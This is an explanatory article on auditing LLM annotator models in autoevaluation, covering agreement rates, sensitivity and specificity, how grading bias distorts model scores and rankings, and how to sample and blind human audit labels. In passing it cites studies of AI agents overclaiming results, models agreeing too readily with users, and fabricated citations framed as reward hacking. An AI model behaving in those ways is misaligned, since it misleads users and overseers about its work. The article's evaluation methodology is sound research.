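# Annotator model quality in autoevaluation: its limits and how to check it

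## What autoevaluation is and how a grader can be wrong

Autoevaluation is the practice of estimating how well an AI system performs from labels that another model has given its outputs. People traditionally did this labeling, but in autoevaluation the model does most or all of it. The model that labels is the annotator model, or annotator; many papers call it a judge, an autorater or, if it is a large language model (LLM), an LLM-as-a-judge. The system being tested is the evaluated model. A human label is a person's verdict on an output, and it is the standard for deciding whether the annotator's verdict was right.

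*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) splits autoevaluation into two stages. An annotator labels a large set of unlabelled data, and the evaluator then scores the evaluated model on those labels. Suppose a company wants to know how often its support chatbot answers correctly. It collects 10,000 answers, runs an annotator that marks each one right or wrong, and reports the share marked right. No person has to read the answers, but every marking mistake goes into the score, where nobody can see it.

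People accept that risk because human marking is slow and expensive. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate machine-learning papers, and found that an expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt. An LLM annotator graded one for about $66. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts averaged more than an hour per comparison. For *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues spent an estimated 200 hours labelling the feedback that five language models wrote on 366 faulty student programs. A developer who relies on human labels has to repeat the labelling for each new model.

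### From text metrics to model graders

Researchers scored text by machine long before chatbots. Corston-Oliver, Gamon and Brockett applied machine learning to the evaluation of machine translation in 2001. BLEU, a metric for translations, followed in 2002, and ROUGE, a metric for summaries, in 2004. Both score a text by how much its wording overlaps with reference texts. This is tolerable when a good output has to resemble the reference, but it fails on open-ended questions, where two good answers may have almost no phrases in common.

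In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) systematically studied the use of a strong language model as a grader. They wrote 80 two-part questions (MT-Bench), collected answers from six chatbots, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose between pairs of answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, chose between the same pairs. It agreed with people on 85% of comparisons, while two people agreed with each other on 81%. The "over 80% agreement" reported in the abstract became the standard argument for using model graders.

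The 85% covers only the comparisons in which both sides picked a winner, which leaves out about a third of the votes. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and Zheng and colleagues counted contradictory verdicts as ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random choice would give 33%. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Evaluators usually want to tell closely matched systems apart.

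Using stronger models has hardly changed how often annotators agree with human labels. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 annotators on MT-Bench, including the leading models of April 2026, and found agreement between 79% and 85%, excluding human ties. The human labels probably explain part of this, because people disagree about which answer they prefer and an annotator can't agree with both sides.

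Boyeau and colleagues asked how good the annotator has to be for prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a small set of human labels to remove the annotator's average error from the score. In their experiments, a better annotator could replace more human labels, but one whose labels were uncorrelated with the truth could replace none.

### Three forms of grading

In pass/fail grading, the annotator judges one output and answers yes or no. For example, *PaperBench* breaks its 20 papers into 8,316 requirements, grades whether an attempt meets each one, and takes a weighted average of those verdicts as the final score. In rating, the annotator gives a single output a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the annotator picks the better of two answers to the same question, sometimes with the option of a tie.

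Pass/fail verdicts don't record degrees of quality, but they are easier to check against human judgments. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, compared the same annotators with human graders on a three-level scale and on pass/fail. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (an average of per-category accuracy scores), rose from 0.53–0.57 on the three-level scale to 0.72–0.76 on pass/fail. Some of that increase comes from having fewer options, since two graders marking at random agree more often with two options than with three.

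Ratings record degrees of quality, but their scale has no fixed meaning. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the annotator changes. Pairwise comparison needs no scale and can detect small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 10 pairs for 5 systems to 190 for 20.

An annotator forced to choose between two answers can also pick a winner when they are about equally good. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models 29 pairs of answers, deliberately close in quality. When the models rated each answer separately, the average gap was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, and neither model rated one set of answers significantly higher overall. The same models still picked winners when asked to choose. *Pairwise or Pointwise?*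 (2025) found that pairwise verdicts are also easier to manipulate than absolute scores. Irrelevant features that the annotator likes flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores.

The kinds of error an annotator can make also depend on the form of grading. In a pairwise comparison, an error is picking the answer that people did not prefer. Neither answer is the "positive" one, so a plain agreement rate describes the result fairly well. Pass/fail grading needs more care because an annotator can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one, and these two errors can have very different rates. For ratings, the natural measure is annotator bias, which is the average score the annotator gives minus the average score people would give.

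### A worked example

People label 200 answers from an evaluated model and find 160 right and 40 wrong. The annotator model grades the same answers without seeing the human labels. It passes 144 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. The 200 answers, with both sets of labels, are the audit set.

| | People: right | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator passes | 144 | 12 | 156 |
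| Annotator fails | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Four numbers follow from the table.

- The **agreement rate** is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match: (144 + 28) / 200 = 86%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly right answers that the annotator passes: 144 / 160 = 0.90.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly wrong answers that it fails: 28 / 40 = 0.70.
- **Youden's J** is sensitivity plus specificity minus one: 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60.

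J is the share of right answers an annotator passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. The annotator here passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.6. An annotator that guesses passes both kinds equally often and has a J of 0, while a perfect one has a J of 1. If J is negative, the annotator passes wrong answers more often than right ones, and reversing its verdicts would improve them.

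The agreement rate depends on both the annotator's quality and the make-up of the audit set. It equals the share of right answers times sensitivity plus the share of wrong answers times specificity, here 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86. If the same annotator, with the same sensitivity and specificity, grades a weaker model that is right only 40% of the time, agreement falls to 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.78. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing pass/fail annotators by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.80 here. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks annotators exactly as J does, and neither measure depends on the mix of right and wrong answers.

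The example annotator errs towards leniency, passing 30% of wrong answers and failing 10% of right ones. Real annotators' errors can be more lopsided. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists whose correct marks were known by construction. The model misjudged 4.72% of items. It accepted 10.4% of the items missing from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those present, so nearly all of its mistakes raised the score.

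### Random and systematic error

An annotator's error is random if it appears in some runs of the same grading but not others, and systematic if it recurs in the same direction.

Yagubyan measured random error by repeating each pairwise comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the annotator's own majority, and the rate reached 56% on one question. He shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of those flips may reflect a bias toward one position. A majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability on average, but that verdict may still be wrong.

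Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, show algebraically why more data cannot remove systematic error. They take *n* questions, *m* answers to each, and *K* annotators drawn from a panel of *P*, and split the variance of the average score into four terms, each with its own source of variation *V*:

$$\text{Variance} = \frac{V_{\text{questions}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{n \times m} + \frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{n \times m \times K} + \frac{V_{\text{annotators}}}{K} \times \frac{P-K}{P-1}$$

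The first three terms come from differences between questions, variation between answers to one question, and leftover noise. All three shrink as *n* grows. The last term comes from some annotators being stricter than others and does not depend on *n*. On MT-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8.02 out of 10 when it graded itself and 5.99 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded it, with 95% intervals of ±0.15 and ±0.23. Ten times as many questions would narrow the intervals but not the two-point gap. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, similarly found that scores varied two to four times as much between annotators as between reruns of one annotator.

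Adding annotators cancels only the errors on which they differ. Zhu and colleagues measure each annotator against the panel's average, so their formula cannot detect a mistake that the whole panel shares. Jain and colleagues could detect such mistakes because they had human labels. When 14 language models judged feedback on student programs, their majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

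Random error does not always cancel out either. Suppose an annotator has no leaning toward passing or failing answers but gets one verdict in ten wrong by chance. On the 200 answers above, it would pass 144 of the 160 right answers and 4 of the 40 wrong ones. The pass rate would be 74% instead of the true 80%, because there are more right answers to fail by accident than wrong ones to pass. Repeated votes would correct this error, but not a leaning.

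### Reliability without validity

An annotator is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same output again, and valid if that verdict is right. A grader that passes everything has perfect reliability but no validity. On the audit set above, it has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0, yet its agreement rate is 80%, only six points below that of an annotator that can tell good outputs from bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same extreme case to show that the evaluated model would score 100% whatever it does.

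Some real annotators come close to passing everything. Most of the 14 models that Jain and colleagues tested had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity below 25%. Overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. An annotator exactly at those two limits would agree with people about 91% of the time, and one that passed everything would agree about 92.5% of the time.

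A grader that always objects can look good if nobody checks it on good answers. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether annotators notice when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. It includes, as a baseline, a grader that always answers "over", meaning the assistant used information it should have left alone. By the paper's scoring, this grader recognised 67.7% of the errors, more than any of the four language models in the same table, but it also marked every correct response as an error.

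*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a valid annotator should change its verdict when an edit changes the correct verdict, and keep it otherwise. The paper tests this on seven annotators that judged whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. When set to a comparable level of stability, the annotators kept their verdict in 94.5% of the cases where they should have, but changed it in only 31.9% of the cases where they should have.

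Repeatability measures only how consistently a grader gives the same verdict on the same item. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 graded 774 agent runs eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them. This is good evidence that sampling noise did not produce the study's findings, which was the purpose of the check, but it is not evidence that the verdicts were correct. A consistent grader can also be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the annotators they reran (0.992) and also the strongest preference for an answer because of its position.

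A more sophisticated reliability statistic cannot replace human labels either. Zhu computed KR-20, a coefficient of internal consistency from classical test theory, and got 0.5223 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free reference verdicts. The coefficient mostly reflected how he had built the set of answers, and could not distinguish a flawed grader from a perfect one. Measuring how often an annotator is right, and in which direction it errs, requires reference labels.

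### The order of the work

An audit has five steps, and each depends on the one before.

1. **Design the audit.** Decide which outputs people will label, how many, and under what instructions. The audit set has to contain enough wrong answers to measure specificity; in the example above it rests on 40.
2. **Measure agreement.** Fill in the table, compute sensitivity, specificity and J, and add a measure that allows for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa. Then decide whether the annotator is good enough for the job.
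3. **Probe for errors.** Swap the order of two answers, reword the grading question, or change an answer's style while leaving its content alone. A good average can hide a systematic fault that such a test exposes.
4. **Correct the score.** Use the errors measured on the audit set to adjust the result on the unlabelled outputs, and report the uncertainty that the adjustment adds.
5. **Re-audit.** Repeat the check when the annotator, its instructions or the outputs it grades have changed.

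Norman and colleagues propose a validation protocol that covers the second and third steps. It includes a chance-corrected agreement figure, swapped positions, at least three repeat runs and at least two benchmarks of different kinds. They ran their own tests within five weeks and call the results a snapshot, because providers sometimes update hosted models without telling anyone. An annotator can therefore need a new audit even when its user has changed nothing.

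## How grading errors change a model's score and rank

An annotator's pass rate has two sources: the right answers it passes and the wrong answers it lets through. Let θ be the true pass rate, meaning the share of answers that people would pass. Right answers make up θ of the total, and the annotator passes a share of them equal to its sensitivity. Wrong answers make up the other 1 − θ, and it passes a share of them equal to one minus its specificity. The observed rate is the sum of the two:

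$$\text{observed rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives a straight line whose slope is Youden's J:

$$\text{observed rate} = J \times \theta + (1-\text{specificity})$$

The formula is much older than language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it as the classical relationship for misclassified data.

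### What one annotator does to different models

The annotator in the worked example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, so its observed rate is 0.6θ + 0.3. The table shows the annotator's average results per 100 answers for models of different quality.

| True rate | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Observed rate | Annotator bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 15 | 60% | +10 points |
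| 75% | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75% | 0 |
| 80% | 72 | 6 | 78% | −2 points |
| 90% | 81 | 3 | 84% | −6 points |

The annotator has the same error rates for every model, yet it overrates the weakest by 10 points and underrates the strongest by 6. It passes 30% of wrong answers, but the strongest model is right 90% of the time, so it gives only 10 wrong answers in 100 and the annotator passes three of them. The annotator also fails nine of the 90 right answers.

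Lee and colleagues plot an annotator with these same error rates and derive the true rate at which its bias changes sign. That rate is the error rate on wrong answers divided by the sum of the two error rates, here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. For a strict annotator with the two error rates swapped, the bias would change sign at 25%. That annotator would underrate any model with a true rate above 25%, which includes almost any model worth testing.

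With this annotator, a model that is always wrong would score 30% and a perfect one would score 90%. If several strong models all score just below 90%, they may have very little left to improve.

Differences between models shrink too. A model that is right 90% of the time leads one that is right 80% of the time by 10 points, but their observed scores are 84% and 78%, a lead of 6. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant term in the formula and leaves J times the true gap. The smaller gap takes more data to detect. For a 95% interval around the expected difference to exclude zero, about 100 answers per model would be enough with human labels, but about 330 would be needed with this annotator's labels.

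All of this assumes that the same annotator graded every model. Lee and colleagues warn that some reported progress may be an artefact of grading, because different evaluation procedures have biases of different sizes and directions. Suppose a developer grades last year's model with the annotator above and this year's with a newer one that has a sensitivity of 0.95 and the same specificity of 0.70. If both models are right 80% of the time, they score 78% and 82%, and the developer reports a four-point gain even though accuracy hasn't changed.

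### Why high agreement does not protect a ranking

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model and J is positive, the annotator's errors shrink the gaps between scores but don't change their order. The order can change when error rates differ between the evaluated models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how severe this problem can be for an annotator with a given agreement rate.

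The argument depends on the difference between disagreement and annotator bias. Disagreement is the share of all answers that were wrong but passed plus the share that were right but failed, and annotator bias is the first share minus the second. Of the 200 answers in the worked example, the annotator passed 12 wrong ones (6%) and failed 16 right ones (8%). Disagreement is therefore 14%, but the bias is only −2 percentage points because most of the errors offset each other.

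An annotator's agreement rate does not guarantee that its errors offset each other. An annotator with agreement *r* has a bias of 1 − *r* if all its errors are wrong answers passed, and −(1 − *r*) if they are all right answers failed. With 86% agreement, it could therefore score a model anywhere from 14 points too high to 14 points too low. These extremes are possible only if the model gives enough wrong answers to pass or right answers to fail. For example, an annotator cannot pass 14 wrong answers in 100 if the model gave only five.

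The danger for a ranking comes when the annotator leans one way on one model and the other way on its rival. Say it agrees with people on 90% of answers for both of these models:

- Model A is right 70% of the time. All the annotator's errors are wrong answers passed, so A scores 80%.
- Model B is right 85% of the time. All the annotator's errors are right answers failed, so B scores 75%.

Model B is better by 15 points but scores 5 points lower. In general, the two biases can close a gap of up to 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the agreement rate, so agreement alone guarantees the correct order only for models that differ by more than that. At the 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, the models must differ by more than 30 points. Dorner and colleagues note that leading models commonly differ by low single digits, and that without further assumptions, guaranteeing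 their ranking would require agreement above 99% on each model.

This is a worst case, and it doesn't mean that an annotator with 85% agreement usually gets rankings wrong. The full effect occurs only if the annotator's errors raise one model's score and lower the other's, though this can happen in a fairly ordinary way.

### How a weaker annotator can reverse the order

Dorner and colleagues consider an annotator that answers the test questions itself and marks a model right whenever the two answers match. They assume that each question has only two possible answers, and that every evaluated model is right wherever the annotator is right and on some other questions as well. Under those conditions, the annotator's grades put the models in exactly the reverse of their true order.

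The proof is short. Take an annotator that is right on 84 of 100 questions.

1. On those 84 questions every evaluated model is also right. The answers match, so each model gets 84 points.
2. On the other 16 the annotator is wrong. A model that is right there gives a different answer and gets no point.
3. A model that is wrong there must give the same wrong answer as the annotator, since there are only two options. It gets a point for its mistake.
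4. All of a model's mistakes fall within those 16 questions. Its score is therefore 84 plus the number of questions it got wrong.

In this example, an annotator grades 100 answers from each model and passes every wrong answer but only 84 right ones. A model that is right on 88 questions scores 84 + 12 = 96, one that is right on 94 scores 84 + 6 = 90, and a perfect model scores 84, the lowest of the three. The annotator grades 84% of answers correctly for each model, yet its specificity is zero. Its J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is therefore negative for both imperfect models.

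Real models are not strictly better than one another, but Dorner and colleagues cite earlier findings that, on real data, the more accurate of two classifiers tends to be right on nearly every item the other gets right, and on some others too. They illustrate the effect on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used answers from GPT-4, which is right on 84% of the questions, to grade Claude Sonnet and several fictitious improvements on it, made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. For a more realistic test, they had Llama 3 70B, which is right 79% of the time, grade the ten best models on HELM, a public leaderboard, as of July 2024. That ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. With four options, two models that are both wrong can choose different answers, so a shared mistake is less certain than in the proof.

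The most important assumption is that grading an answer is about as hard as producing one. An annotator won't necessarily make the evaluated model's mistakes if it has a reference solution or if the task is easier to check than to do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same mechanism more widely on HELM. Each annotator model inflated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their answers right when it had made the same mistakes. It also underrated more accurate models.

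An annotator can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones, as in the worked example, and still rank every pair correctly. The order changes only if the bias falls faster than the true score rises. In the worked example, the bias falls by 0.4 points for each point of true improvement, so the annotator's score still rises by 0.6. In the two-answer proof, the bias falls by 2 points for each point of true improvement, so the annotator's score drops by 1.

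The choice of annotator can change how models rank. When Zhu and colleagues had five models grade one another on MT-Bench, three different models came first depending on the annotator. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place on its own grades but came last in the panel's consensus. Rankings varied less on MindEval, a benchmark with domain-specific rubrics, where four of the five annotators produced the same order. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such rubrics may leave an annotator less room to favour its own style.

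There is also some evidence that grading errors tend to occur where they do less harm. Brocai and Becker (2026), discussed in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), found that disagreement in text ranking is concentrated on pairs of similar quality, which limits its effect on the final order. This helps least when the systems being compared are close in quality.

### More labels shrink the interval and leave the bias

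An evaluator who doubts a result often runs the annotator on more answers, since its labels are cheap. The table shows the effect of adding answers for the model that is right 90% of the time, which the annotator in the worked example scores at 84% on average.

| Answers graded | Typical 95% interval | Contains the true 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76.8% to 91.2% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 81.7% to 86.3% | No |
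| 10,000 | 83.3% to 84.7% | No |

The usual formula for a confidence interval treats each label as correct, so the interval shows how precisely the evaluator has estimated the *annotator's* pass rate. With 100 answers, the interval is wide enough to include the true pass rate, but with 10,000 it is so narrow that it excludes the true rate, even though the larger sample makes the report look more trustworthy.

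Grading errors distort comparisons between models in the same way. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, and the annotator has a sensitivity of 0.90 on each. It passes 30% of the first model's wrong answers and 50% of the second's, perhaps because the second model's mistakes are more persuasive. The models' average scores are then 78% and 82%. A standard significance test at the 5% level should find a difference between equally good models 5% of the time, but here it would find one 17% of the time with 200 answers per model, 61% with 1,000, and almost every time with 10,000.

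*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) fitted two ranking models to the same real votes from MT-Bench. One was the usual ranking model, and the other added terms for annotator effects. Adding those terms substantially shifted the LLMs' estimated abilities. Collecting more comparisons under the same protocol could not have produced that change.

Adding annotators can fail for a similar reason. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* found that, in its pairwise comparisons, annotators tended to disagree with the human vote on the same items, and a majority vote of five did no better than the best single annotator.

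### False findings at high agreement

Researchers in several fields now use annotators to score experiments. Many label a small sample by hand, report that the annotator agrees well with people, and then run ordinary significance tests on its raw scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated this practice to see how often it produces a false positive, meaning a significant difference between groups whose true scores do not differ.

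The simulations covered pass/fail labels, continuous scores from 0 to 1, and ratings on a five-point scale. Arawjo varied the annotator's random noise from almost nothing to far more than the real variation in the scores, and added systematic biases of up to 0.30 standard deviations of the true scores. Then he grouped the results by how well the annotator agreed with people. The tests should have produced false positives 5% of the time.

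On five-point ratings, the false-positive rate was *highest* when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 on most of the usual measures. These included quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. This range counts as "almost perfect" on a common scale for interpreting kappa. The rate returned to 5% only when agreement passed 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with the correlation between annotator and human. On pass/fail labels, it fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but an annotator with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time in one case.

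The first of two reasons for this result is that a bias only affects a comparison if it differs between the groups. An annotator that adds half a point to every score leaves the difference between two groups unchanged, while one that adds half a point to only one group's scores changes it. Arawjo calls these constant and differential bias. Agreement measures are poor at detecting differential bias. A correlation can be unaffected by a systematic shift, and quadratic-weighted kappa can stay high despite one.

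Noise also affects the result. When agreement is low, random error spreads the scores so widely that the test can detect very little, including the annotator's favouritism. As the noise falls, agreement rises and the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the bias. In a simple calculation, an annotator favours one of two groups of 100 items by 0.30 standard deviations, although their true quality is equal. If its scores correlate with the human ones at 0.32 within each group, a standard test gives a false positive about 10% of the time. The rate rises to 47% at a correlation of 0.89 and 56% with no noise.

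At the very top of the range, rounding removes the effect of bias on five-point ratings. A bias of 0.30 standard deviations was about a third of a point on Arawjo's scale. An annotator with that bias and no noise would round back to the correct rating every time, so both the bias and the disagreement would disappear. A little noise pushes some items over the half-point threshold, and more of them in the favoured group. On a seven-point scale, where half a point is a smaller part of the spread, the peak moved up to between 0.92 and 0.95.

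The pattern appears when the bias stays fixed while the noise falls. A better real annotator may well have less of both, so the pattern is not a reason to prefer a worse one. The simulations do show that high agreement can't guarantee a reliable significance test, because the same agreement figure can occur with very different amounts of differential bias. Arawjo found that plain percentage agreement was no safer a guide.

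He also tested real annotators on four sets of human-labelled data, where the uncorrected tests gave false positives between 57% and 97% of the time, depending on the test. The design was deliberately harsh, since each group's scores came from a different annotator grading the same items. This is more like a developer changing annotators between model versions than an ordinary comparison.

### A spurious finding from a validated annotator

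Arawjo demonstrates how this could reach publication, using real essays and annotators but an invented researcher. The researcher has 860 pieces of student writing on four topics and wants to know whether quality differs by topic. Six language models from six providers score each piece, guided by examples that human experts had rated, and the researcher averages their scores. To validate the result, two people independently score 30 randomly chosen pieces per topic without knowing the topic. Quadratic-weighted kappa between the people and the panel of models is 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement".

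The researcher then tests the panel's raw scores. The scores differ between topics in the overall test (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairwise comparisons are significant after correcting for multiple testing. For example, essays on distance learning score 0.17 points lower than those on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003).

Trained raters had scored every essay in the collection, so the correct result is known. Their scores do not differ significantly across the four topics (p = 0.47), with averages between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5. The panel had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06. These errors are tiny on a five-point scale, but with 860 essays they were enough to make the topics appear to differ. A test that used the 120 human-labelled essays to correct for annotator bias found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

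The researcher would not have discovered the problem by validating on a different sample. Arawjo redrew the sample of 30 pieces per topic 300 times, and the median kappa was 0.63, which still counts as "substantial" agreement. The false finding did not depend on the sample, because it came from the panel's scores on all 860 essays.

He chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the case shows that a careful procedure can fail, but not how often. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) provides evidence that such failures are systematic. It compared statistical conclusions drawn from model annotations of text with those drawn from correct labels. Wrong conclusions typically came from a clearly different estimate of the effect, and seldom from a result that fell just on the other side of the significance threshold. The difference was clearest where the model's labels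 gave an effect with the wrong sign.

Bias can also hide a real effect. In a second demonstration, Arawjo used synthetic data to simulate an annotator that rewards long answers and a change to a feedback tool that makes its answers shorter and better. The true improvement was 1.5 points out of 25. But over 60 items, the annotator scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one, even though its intraclass correlation with the human labels was a reassuring 0.83.

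### When raw scores still rank models correctly

Given enough data, raw scores rank models correctly if the annotator's bias is the same for every model. If an annotator scores every model five points too high, each score is wrong, but the order of the models and the gaps between their scores are still correct. The order is also correct if the annotator's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model and J is positive, although the gaps shrink.

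Dorner and colleagues prove a third condition that does not require the biases to match. If the bias on each model is less than half the smallest gap between any two models' true scores, enough data will give the right order. For models 4 points apart, each score would have to be less than 2 points from the truth on average.

An annotator can rank models correctly without agreeing closely with the correct answers. In another MMLU experiment, Dorner and colleagues used an artificial annotator that gave the correct answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly, because its mistakes did not depend on which model it was grading and so affected every score by the same rule. By the formula above, models that are right 80% and 90% of the time would score about 51% and 55% with such an annotator. Those scores are far too low to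 use as estimates of accuracy, but they are in the right order. GPT-4 was correct 84% of the time but preserved the ranking less well, because its mistakes resembled those of the models it graded.

An evaluator cannot tell from the raw scores whether the bias is equal across models. To find out, the evaluator needs human labels on outputs from each model being compared, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring error rates separately for every pairing of annotator and evaluated model. If the evaluator corrects one model's scores using error rates measured on another, the corrected comparison can still favour the wrong model, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns.

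## Choosing the answers that people will label

Auditors measure the annotator model's error rates on a small set of answers and assume that those rates hold for the rest. This is reasonable only if the audit set resembles the outputs to be scored and the annotator has not influenced the human labels. The safest order of work is to settle the question and rubric first, then draw a random sample from the outputs to be scored, and then have people label it without seeing the annotator's verdicts. The sample should exclude any answers used to tune the annotator's prompt.

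### Settling the question first

People and the annotator have to answer the same question. If the rubric changes halfway through labelling, early and late labels measure different things, and the difference appears in the audit as annotator error.

A vague rubric causes a similar problem. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two people agreed well on whether an answer was accurate (Cohen's kappa 0.80) but much less on which of 13 types of error it contained (0.41, even with partial credit). The paper attributes the lower agreement mostly to guidelines that left room for interpretation, and uses the error types only descriptively. A pilot in which two people label a few dozen answers will usually show where the rubric is unclear, but those answers then count as tuning data.

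When a pipeline combines several annotator decisions into one label, people should check the final label. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) did this because most of the individual decisions could be correct even when the final label was wrong. For example, if five independent checks are each right 95% of the time, all five are right on only 77% of answers.

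### Sampling from everything that enters the score

Hand-picked answers can make an annotator look better than it is. Suppose the annotator catches 90% of blatant mistakes and 50% of subtle ones, and wrong answers divide evenly between the two kinds. Its specificity is 0.70, but an audit set with only blatant mistakes would put it at 0.90. A random sample contains both kinds in roughly their true proportions. An evaluator comparing models needs such a sample from each one.

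The sample should also include outputs that never reach the annotator, because they may contain more errors than the ones it judges. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic verifier checked citations first, and the annotator could overrule its findings that a citation was fabricated or unverifiable. The author labelled 150 citations without seeing the pipeline's evidence. Of the labelled citations, the annotator was right about 43 of the 45 that it had declared real after overruling the verifier. Only 12 of the 20 that the verifier had accepted, and the annotator had therefore never examined, were correct.

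### Labelling blind

People who see a verdict before giving their own tend to move towards it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* accepts that people avoid this anchoring if they grade first, but warns that they then have no support. People are poor at reducing a long answer and a complex rubric to one number, and two people may read the rubric differently.

Labelling in two stages can give people more information without losing the blind judgement. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether models can judge machine-learning research that contains an inserted flaw. Its human validators first compared the original design with the tampered one without knowing which was which, and later judged whether the inserted flaw was valid. They rejected 17 items, and in each case they had earlier preferred the tampered design or found the comparison unclear.

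Other clues can influence people too. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which AI agents write programs that look for bugs in code, hid the annotator's labels and reasons, the identity of the model and its supporting software, and the final results.

A later review can undo the blinding. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented code libraries and functions, researchers labelled 138 responses blind, then re-examined every disagreement with the annotator. Agreement with the resulting labels was 94%. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise agreement but never lower it, because mistakes that people and the annotator share are not re-examined. In the worked example, people and the annotator disagree on 28 of 200 answers. If the reviewers reverse 7 human labels, agreement rises from 86% to 89.5%, regardless of how many of the 172 matching verdicts are wrong. A fairer review would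 include a random sample of the matches, without telling the reviewers which answers were matches and which were disagreements.

### Keeping tuning answers out

Evaluators often try several prompts on a set of labelled answers and keep the one whose labels agree most often with people's. That prompt's agreement rate on those answers is partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true agreement rate of 86%. If their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 90% or 91% on 200 answers, but it would average 86% on new ones. In practice the inflation is smaller, though not zero, because different prompts tend to fail on the same answers.

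Arawjo notes that tools built around LLM annotators rarely separate the data for aligning the annotator from the data for validating it, although machine-learning researchers routinely keep validation and test sets apart. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models that agree too readily with users, did keep its alignment and validation data separate. None of the 299 prompt–response pairs in its audit came from its grader's bank of precedents.

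An audit set also becomes a tuning set if the evaluator uses the results to rewrite the prompt and then tests the new prompt on the same answers, so auditing the new prompt requires a new sample.

### How many answers

The usual 95% margin for a proportion *p* measured on *n* answers is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For specificity, *n* is the number of *wrong* answers. The worked example has 40 of them and a specificity of 0.70, so the margin is about 14 points, and the true value could plausibly be from 0.56 to 0.84. Sensitivity is estimated from 160 right answers and has a margin of under 5 points. Youden's J is calculated from both, so their uncertainties combine, and it is 0.60 give or take 0.15.

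The table shows how many labels a tighter margin on specificity would need.

| Margin on specificity | Wrong answers needed | Labels needed if 20% are wrong | Labels needed if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 40 | 200 | 800 |
| 10 points | 81 | 405 | 1,620 |
| 5 points | 323 | 1,615 | 6,460 |
| 3 points | 897 | 4,485 | 17,940 |

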